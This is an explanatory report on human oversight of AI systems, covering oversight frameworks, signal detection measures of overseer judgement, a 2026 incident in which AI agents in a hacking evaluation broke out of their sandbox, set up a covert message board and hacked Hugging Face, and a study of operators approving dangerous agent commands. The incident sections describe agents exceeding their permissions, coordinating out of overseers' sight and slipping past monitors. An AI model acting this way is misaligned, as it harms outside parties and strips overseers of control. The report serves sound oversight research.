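# Human oversight as a way to stop AI systems: who notices a problem, and how reliable their judgement is

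## What must happen for a person to stop an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and intervene when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and AI developers rely on it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It is often the last safeguard, meant to catch the errors that remain after engineers have made the system as reliable as they can.

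The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks that merely including a human is unlikely to keep an automated system from harming people. Several things have to go right between a system failing and somebody stopping it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets them out in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

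### Who watches, and when

An overseer is any person whose task is to watch an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. Operators are overseers who supervise a system while it is in use, for example by approving its actions before it carries them out. The test team is the developer's staff and contractors who examine a model before release. Outside evaluators test or audit a developer's systems, but the developer does not employ them.

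How a person can stop an AI system depends on the stage it has reached. During training, the developer's staff can halt a run. Before release, the test team and any outside evaluators look for dangerous behaviour, and the company can withhold the model if they find it. Once the system is in use, an operator can block a single action, and whoever runs the system can withdraw it. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg similarly distinguishes design time, inspection time and run time in her seminar talk, included in the report *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. She points out that the AI Act's oversight duty covers only the period of use, so it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by oversight.

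The moments when a person can stop an AI system differ in what the person can know and how quickly they must decide. A test team can repeat an experiment and argue about the result, but it sees staged situations. An operator sees the real situation but may have only seconds to decide.

Overseers also differ in what they know. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role usually goes either to experts in the field where the system is used or to people trained to detect AI failures. A doctor can tell that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing much about how the software fails, while a software specialist may know how it fails but be unable to tell that the diagnosis is wrong.

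### From evidence to a stop

Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also be able to act, which includes having the authority to do so. Finally, the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances, including the time left.

One of their worked examples is a radiologist who reads CT scans of the head with an AI tool. The tool marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves urgent-looking scans up the worklist. Suppose a patient arrives with stroke symptoms and the scan shows a small bleed, but the tool doesn't flag it. The radiologist then needs to notice the bleed, because doctors treat some strokes with drugs that dissolve clots, and those drugs make a bleed worse.

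She first has to see the evidence. Here she mostly can, since the scan is on her screen and she can read it without the tool. But the image will be blurred if the patient moved in the scanner. A scan may also have no flag only because it never reached the tool's server, and on a busy screen this can look just like an all-clear. An unflagged scan may also wait behind the flagged ones in her worklist.

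Some problems are visible only across many patients. If the tool has begun to miss bleeds since the hospital changed its scanner, each miss looks like an isolated error, and only someone with the records of many cases can see the pattern. This is why Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for trends across many cases. In the radiology example, senior radiologists and safety staff use audit logs and performance dashboards for systemic oversight. Regulators and compliance officers provide a third kind, compliance oversight, by enforcing legal and contractual duties.

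Next, the radiologist has to notice the bleed. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. People are not good at monitoring when little happens, and it gets harder as the machine improves. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which a more reliable system makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. A radiologist who has found the tool right on several hundred scans has less reason to search the next one, and she is wrongly reassured when it flags nothing. Researchers use the term automation bias for the general tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking,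 even when it is wrong.

After she notices something, she still has to interpret it. She may take a small bright spot for a harmless calcification, in which case the tool appears to be right and she signs the report. Her interpretation depends on her experience and on what she expected to find, and the tool can shape that expectation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points to anchoring, in which people who see a system's verdict first tend to pick out the information that agrees with it. Heatmaps and confidence scores are meant to remedy this, but a misleading heatmap directs her attention to the wrong place, and a badly calibrated score gives her too much or too little confidence.

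If the radiologist judges correctly, whether she can act depends on which kind of stop is needed. She has the authority to ignore or override the tool's output for her patient, correct the report and alert the clinical team, but not to switch the tool off for the department. Senior radiologists and safety staff can restrict or suspend its use, and regulators can withdraw its certification. If she suspects that the tool is missing bleeds in general, she has to report it to someone else, and the chain starts again with a new person. Her report has to reach someone who reads it and recognises that it is more than one colleague's complaint.

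Gaube and colleagues use "capability" to include authority, skill, an understanding of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and willingness. A radiologist with full formal authority may still hesitate to reject the output of a tool that her hospital has just bought.

The last condition is feasibility. Correcting one report takes moments, but the correction has to reach the emergency team before they give the drug. Suspending the tool takes longer and is more disruptive, because the department then has to read every scan unaided. A fallback makes such a stop practicable, as the same authors' air traffic example shows. Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup with just enough functions to let every aircraft land safely if the main system becomes unusable. Without such a fallback, an overseer may have a stop button but no practicable way to use it. For systems made of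 many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all, and that developers may have to build in limits beforehand.

### Why the chain is weaker than its links

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, all five succeed only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even though each step would look reliable if inspected alone. Perfecting one step raises the total only to 66%. The overall success rate also can't exceed that of the weakest step. If the radiologist's warnings reach the right person one time in five, better training in reading scans can't raise the overall rate above 20%.

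The steps are probably not independent. A radiologist working through a backlog at night is likely to be worse at noticing, worse at interpreting and slower to pick up the phone. When failures cluster, the chance that all five steps succeed is higher than 59%. It would reach 90% if all five always failed on the same cases, and fall to 50% if no two ever did. But the higher figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the cases where every step fails may well be the crowded and confusing ones where a stop matters most.

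The 90% is only an illustration. Gaube and colleagues present a conceptual framework and give no success rates. They tried it out by filling in a template for four settings (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis), but did not measure how overseers performed. In the hiring case, two people had formal responsibility for oversight, and writing down their roles showed that each might leave the job to the other. Adding a second overseer therefore does not necessarily add another chance to catch a problem.

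### What the overseer needs

The chain describes events. Sterz and colleagues focus instead on the person, and identify four conditions an overseer must meet for oversight to reduce risk.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or raising objections in a workplace that ignores them by default.

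Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risk is, and which action would reduce it. The radiologist doesn't need to know why the tool missed the bleed, as long as she knows that it did and that she should change the report.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Drunkenness or severe lack of sleep removes it, and the job itself can too. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective, even though the overseer may not be at fault.

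An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give reasonable weight to other people's interests. An overseer of an admissions system who deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes matters worse. Conflicts of interest can cause similar but milder harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper.

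The conditions map fairly well onto the chain. Epistemic access covers the steps from available evidence to correct interpretation, and causal power covers authority and feasibility. Self-control matters throughout, because a distracted overseer neither notices nor acts. Fitting intentions correspond to willingness in Gaube's framework. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. It follows that an organisation that gives an overseer a pseudo-option cannot fairly hold that person responsible for the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers nonetheless become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused.

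The definition relies on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" without specifying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is deliberate, since a factory and a university need different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This is reasonable as philosophy, but a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists are effective overseers needs something it can count.

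### Measuring judgement

For the part of the chain that consists of detecting and interpreting, psychologists have a standard method, signal detection theory. It applies wherever someone has to decide from uncertain evidence whether a thing is present or absent. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who look for errors in AI outputs. Every such decision has one of four outcomes. Imagine that the radiologist checks 1,000 outputs of the tool, of which 50 are wrong:

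| | She objects | She lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong (50) | Hit: 40 | Miss: 10 |
| The output is right (950) | False alarm: 95 | Correct rejection: 855 |

Her catch rate (H), the share of real problems that she flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Her false alarm rate (F), the share of harmless cases that she flags, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Although these rates are good, 95 of her 135 objections are mistaken, because right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. Colleagues who see only her objections might conclude that she objects too readily.

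The theory assumes that each case gives the overseer an impression of how strong the evidence for a problem is. Wrong outputs tend to give stronger impressions than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer objects whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. Two quantities then describe her performance. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression that wrong outputs give and the average that right outputs give, and measures how well she tells them apart. The threshold, c, measures how much evidence she requires before objecting. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, which reports an experiment on visual perception, gives the usual formulas:

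d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The radiologist's sensitivity is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her threshold is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Zero would be neutral, so her positive threshold means she leans towards letting outputs pass.

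Now suppose that by the end of a long shift her catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60%. That figure alone does not reveal what has happened to her judgement, as these invented cases show:

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| End of the shift, judgement worse | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| End of the shift, more reluctant to object | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
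| Someone who objects to 90% of outputs at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

In one version of the evening, she has become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, and in the other she tells them apart as well as she did in the morning but wants more evidence before she speaks up. Rest or a clearer display might help in the first case, while the second calls for examining what she risks by objecting. A high catch rate does not show good judgement, since the person with the highest rate in the table cannot tell good outputs from bad ones at all.

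*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this criticism of a large body of research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Many of those studies report that people detect fewer targets as time passes. The usual explanation is that their sensitivity declines, but a stricter threshold would have the same effect. The false alarm rate should distinguish the two explanations, since it rises when sensitivity falls and drops when the threshold becomes stricter. But in many of these experiments false alarms are close to zero from the start, so they can barely drop, and researchers cannot tell which explanation is right. The same problem arises in AI oversight. A hospital that records only the errors its radiologists caught cannot calculate F, and one that tests them on a few easy cases may get an F of zero, for which z has no finite value. Analysts can add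 half a count to the empty cell, as *Mistaking imagination for reality* does, but with few cases the correction itself changes the result.

A high threshold can be the right one, depending on how common problems are and how much harm each kind of error does. If one output in twenty is wrong, a neutral threshold minimises the expected harm only when a missed error is nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed bleed may be far more harmful than that, in which case the radiologist should object on weaker evidence. A missed spelling mistake in the report is far less harmful, so the radiologist should object only on stronger evidence.

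The method has limits. Its formulas assume that the impressions follow normal distributions of equal width, and somebody has to know which outputs were really wrong. Later scans may settle whether there was a bleed, but there may be no such check for an unfair decision. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that anyone measuring how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. The method also doesn't measure whether a warning leads anyone to stop the system. The radiologist's warning that the tool is missing bleeds counts as a hit whether or not anyone suspends the tool.

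## Who noticed first when AI systems went wrong in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face's staff noticed the break-in and ended it on 13 July. OpenAI did not realise that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July, although its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Both companies have published detailed timelines, some of them to the minute, so the incident is an unusually clear example of how long it can take to stop AI agents after the first sign of trouble.

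The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to learn how well a model can hack and what safeguards it will need on release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work in its public products. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents were looking for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. In a technical report on the incident published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

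### Two warnings before July

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet from runs in which OpenAI had not allowed it. OpenAI writes that around then "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of the forbidden internet access.

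People at OpenAI therefore knew about both kinds of behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how the team interpreted the activity, or whom it told.

The weeks of delay probably affected what the models learned. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In this timeline, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, 16 days after the first unintended internet access. This was apparently the model that later drove the break-in. It trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and OpenAI's review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced it. Closing both in late May would have given the model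 less opportunity to learn such behaviour, though it might still have learned some of it, because OpenAI also found agents using other improvised channels during training.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network. In a port sweep, a program tries many network connections to find out which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

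The first two of the five preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list were clearly met here. The evidence was available, and staff detected it and traced it to the right source. But they failed to interpret it as a reason to intervene.

That judgement may have looked better on the day than it does in hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so staff who stopped every run that resembled hacking would stop many legitimate ones. But a sweep of the company's own network was not part of the exercise, and agents had held administrator rights on the package server since the previous evening. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its staff had handled that month, or how many turned out to be harmless. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff had trouble distinguishing dangerous activity from harmless activity or applied a high threshold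 for stopping runs that had usually worked well.

### A stop that lasted three days

The agents' activity eventually overloaded the package server, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account that the agents had created and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. These were the first measures that effectively stopped the agents, and they came after a breakdown that was hard to overlook.

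OpenAI then rebuilt the server with the known weakness fixed and brought it back online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The responders treated the incident as a server fault. They found the weakness, closed it and restored the service, which was a sensible response for an ordinary compromised server. But the agents that had found the weakness were still running and could look for another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Yet the on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier. The rebuild also wiped the board as a side effect, which removed the clearest evidence of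 coordination from the working system, although OpenAI had kept a copy of the old server's storage.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it released the same day, uses "should have" instead. The second wording is a bigger concession because it implies that the early signals were sufficient grounds to act at the time.

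### Hugging Face finds an intruder

The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command there at 16:07, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of linked servers).

A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The disclosure does not give the hour when a person first noticed the break-in. Staff cut off the agents' access, and the last action in the company's reconstruction was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, about 58 hours after the first loss of data.

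Hugging Face had received signals before then. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of the detailed timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July, reports that several security tools had reacted during the attack. Nobody had raised the priority of their alerts or put them together. The volume of activity explains part of this. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 fell on 11 July, or more than five a minute. Most of the actions failed. In a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes the successful path as hidden in the noise of the failed ones.

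The weekend timing may also have mattered, since AI agents work at the same pace every day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, and three dates are weak evidence that it played a part.

The people who ended the break-in worked for another company and were protecting their own servers. They did not oversee the AI system or know about the test. In one respect their task was easier than an overseer's, because a stranger running commands on a production server is always a problem, whereas in a hacking test the agent may be supposed to run the same commands. Even so, 58 hours was slow. The agents needed less than a quarter of that time to get from their first command to control of several clusters.

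### OpenAI recognises its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had already told law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI learned of the break-in from this disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI's research network at the time.

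The next internal alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, shortly after five in the morning in California, where OpenAI is based. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

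Even then, OpenAI did not connect this activity with Hugging Face until 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. OpenAI identified its own role only after the two companies compared their evidence.

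Luck played a part in this. OpenAI writes that the agents' actions against its own network did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, but did set off the alert that started its response. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, the alert of 19 July would not have come. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the server name, though perhaps later.

Hugging Face contained the break-in six days before OpenAI's security team discovered the activity of 19 July. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the 19 July activity, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI had apparently not known its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI's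 later report supports this.

OpenAI shut the models down in stages after the problem was discovered. It blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed. Staff need to know everywhere a model is running before they can stop it completely, and OpenAI was still working this out nine days after the discovery.

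### How long each stage took

Published accounts disagree on some of the dates. Willison says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. OpenAI's shorter summary lists the rebuilt server under 8 July, while the technical report's event log puts it online on 6 July, two days before agents got past the new restrictions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits the alert on that Sunday.

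The table dates the start of the attack to 11 July, when, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face's own servers were compromised. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on an outside computer. For the message board, the table counts from the first note on 12 May, although OpenAI's log also records a stray file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April.

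| Activity | Began | First sign, and who saw it | Meaning understood | Stopped | Start to first sign | First sign to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange notes and reach the internet | 12 May | About 26 May, a team at OpenAI | After 19 July | 5 July, but back by 8 July | About 14 days | About 40 days |
| Agents control OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 27 June, a monitoring tool and on-call staff | 5 July, as a compromised server | 5 July | 1 day | 8 days |
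| Agents attack OpenAI's own network after the restart | 9 July | 19 July, a monitoring tool | 19–20 July | From 17:37 UTC on 19 July | 10 days | 5.6 hours until the first runs stopped |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, Hugging Face's alert system and staff | By 13 July as a break-in; 20 July as OpenAI's agents | 13 July | At most 58 hours | Not published; at most 58 hours |

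The team noticed the message board within about two weeks, but nearly six more weeks passed before anyone took the server offline. A faster response would have helped more than earlier detection.

The time between a warning sign and a stop at OpenAI also fell from about 40 days to 8 days, and then to less than 6 hours. The company may have grown more alert, particularly after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, but the signs had also become harder to dismiss. In late May there were odd notes and network traffic that should not have been there, whereas by 19 July agents were taking over a cluster. The late-May sighting came 46 days before the break-in and the June alert 14 days before it, so the signs that left the most time to act were also the easiest to dismiss.

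### Unseen, misunderstood or not passed on

OpenAI appears to have missed the renewed activity from 8 to 19 July. In their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works), some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised, and a few declined to take part. OpenAI had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

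By OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved its monitors' ability to detect this sort of behaviour, so the result may not apply to new kinds of problem. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it acts, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff had two weeks' warning and let the run continue.

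When staff responded on 27 June and 5 July, they had evidence of the problem but drew too narrow a conclusion from it. OpenAI explains that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. Security responders know what a compromised server looks like, but a researcher who studies how models behave might have been more struck that agents on separate tasks were working together, and might have expected them to try again after the repair.

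OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, staff found a true but narrow explanation for the alert and treated it as a reason to carry on. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe. If responders took the full 30 minutes, agents working at the average pace of 11 July would still have taken about 160 further actions.

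The late-May sighting is the best evidence of a warning that did not reach the leaders who needed it. One team had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it. OpenAI has not shown, however, that the team understood the danger. If its members understood and told someone who did nothing, they needed a way to reach a person with the authority to stop the training. That would not have helped if they thought the notes were just a harmless curiosity, because they would not have reported them. Messages from late May could show which of these happened, but OpenAI has published none and says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs.

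One of these failures can lead to another within a single incident. If the knowledge had reached the leaders in July, they might have understood the damaged server better, and might then have watched the agents more closely after the restart.

### Why disclosed incidents are a poor sample

Companies seldom publish problems that they stop early, so the public record omits most successful interventions and makes overseers look worse than they are. OpenAI told the maker of the package server about the weakness on 6 July, but the public learned about the June alert and the July stop only after the agents had broken into a company that chose to disclose the break-in. If the stop of 5 July had held, it would probably have stayed internal.

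Problems that nobody notices are also missing, which makes overseers look better. While investigating the break-in, OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used other people's credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI looked for these cases because of a serious incident. A company that has had no such incident may have similar cases in its records without knowing it.

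Disclosed incidents therefore can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because no one knows how many problems went unnoticed. Companies don't report how many harmless runs their staff stopped, so the false alarm rate is also unknown.

The evidence for this incident is also uneven. Two companies with different interests agree on the main events from 11 to 20 July. For late May, 27 June and 5 July, the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of its own conduct, although outside advisers checked some of the findings and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour separately. OpenAI had little reason to invent dates that embarrass it, but it may have had more reason to leave out what its staff said to one another when they first saw the message board.

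## How often do operators catch a dangerous action?

Researchers can measure how often operators catch a dangerous action by planting a problem, called a seeded error, and recording whether the person in charge objects. This rate can't be calculated from disclosed incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a large test of this kind in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

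Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the operator's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that decides whether an action is too risky to run) makes most of these decisions instead.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

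Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many testers, chance would rarely move the human figure by more than about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

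The usual explanation for such a fall is approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many requests for approval. Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers missed so many dangerous commands, though, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. The fall is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

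### Would a person catch what the classifier misses?

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

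A company that used both and let either one stop a command would have caught 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier caught alone.

The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too, perhaps because they looked less alarming. Even 16 catches would have raised the combined rate only to about 90.5%, so the overlap matters less here than the testers' low overall catch rate.

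### The missing false alarm rate

Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate, so outsiders can't calculate their sensitivity.

Usage data offer a rough substitute. Nearly all the permission prompts that Claude Code's real users see are presumably harmless, and users refuse about 3% of them. The table shows what the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would mean if they also refused about 3% of harmless prompts, or if they refused fewer or more. The last column assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous.

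| Harmless prompts refused (assumed) | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c | Share of refusals that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6% |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.45% |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the testers refuse at random. In the middle row, they have some ability to spot danger, but their d′ is well under half the radiologist's 2.12 in the earlier example. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 would be dangerous, and operators would refuse about 14 of those along with almost 3,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of their refusals would be needless, so they would have little reason to keep refusing.

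The same gap leaves the decline over a session unexplained, because Anthropic's figures fit two accounts. Suppose testers began by refusing 3% of harmless prompts. If that share fell to 0.5% by the end, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.93 and they would only have become more willing to approve commands. If it stayed at 3%, their sensitivity would have dropped to about 0.24, and they would have almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

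The classifier's false alarm rate in this experiment is also missing, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of an earlier version. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.6. The cases were different and 52 is a small number, but that d′ is so far above every row of the table that the classifier's advantage is unlikely to come merely from blocking more of everything.

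### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran the study to support a product change and published it in the announcement, so it had reason to want the human figure to be low. The article is also vague about who took part. It describes them as professional testers, but the chart caption that Willison quotes in his comment on the study calls them developers.

The testers had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and they were in a test environment. Some may have noticed the command but approved it because they assumed it couldn't do any damage, and they would have been counted as missing it. People guarding their own company's database would probably look harder. Other features of the study should have made the task easier, though, since the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and the experimenters chose a clearly dangerous command.

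Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. So operators do let some seriously harmful actions through. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to sessions in general.

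The 13.6% is best understood as the catch rate of people who answer prompts while busy with something else and haven't been told to look for danger. People commonly use coding agents this way. The figure is much weaker evidence of how well someone assigned to check a risky change would do, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on).

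### What operators do in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. It had put the figure at 93% in March and doesn't explain the difference. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but a high rate is also consistent with careful review. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts.

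Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it begins a task, so they do read and object when they have something substantial to judge. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and plans that a user would want to change are surely far more common than dangerous commands. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore reflects what users are asked to judge as well as how much attention they give it.

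Many operators skip some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide (a few reports involved both). Most of these users therefore never saw a request to approve the dangerous action.

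Closer attention wouldn't solve the problem with the 31 uninformative prompts. A typical prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in real products are a single line containing the raw command, which gives the operator less information than the other designs it examines. An operator who can't work out the effect from that line has to investigate, guess or trust the agent. Few people investigate, which isn't surprising with dozens of prompts in a session.

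Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how they approve seven types of action. Of these people, 64% said they often or very often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

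Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference is small enough to be chance. Developers can inspect code after the agent has written it, but an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code, so even someone who reviews every line can miss it.
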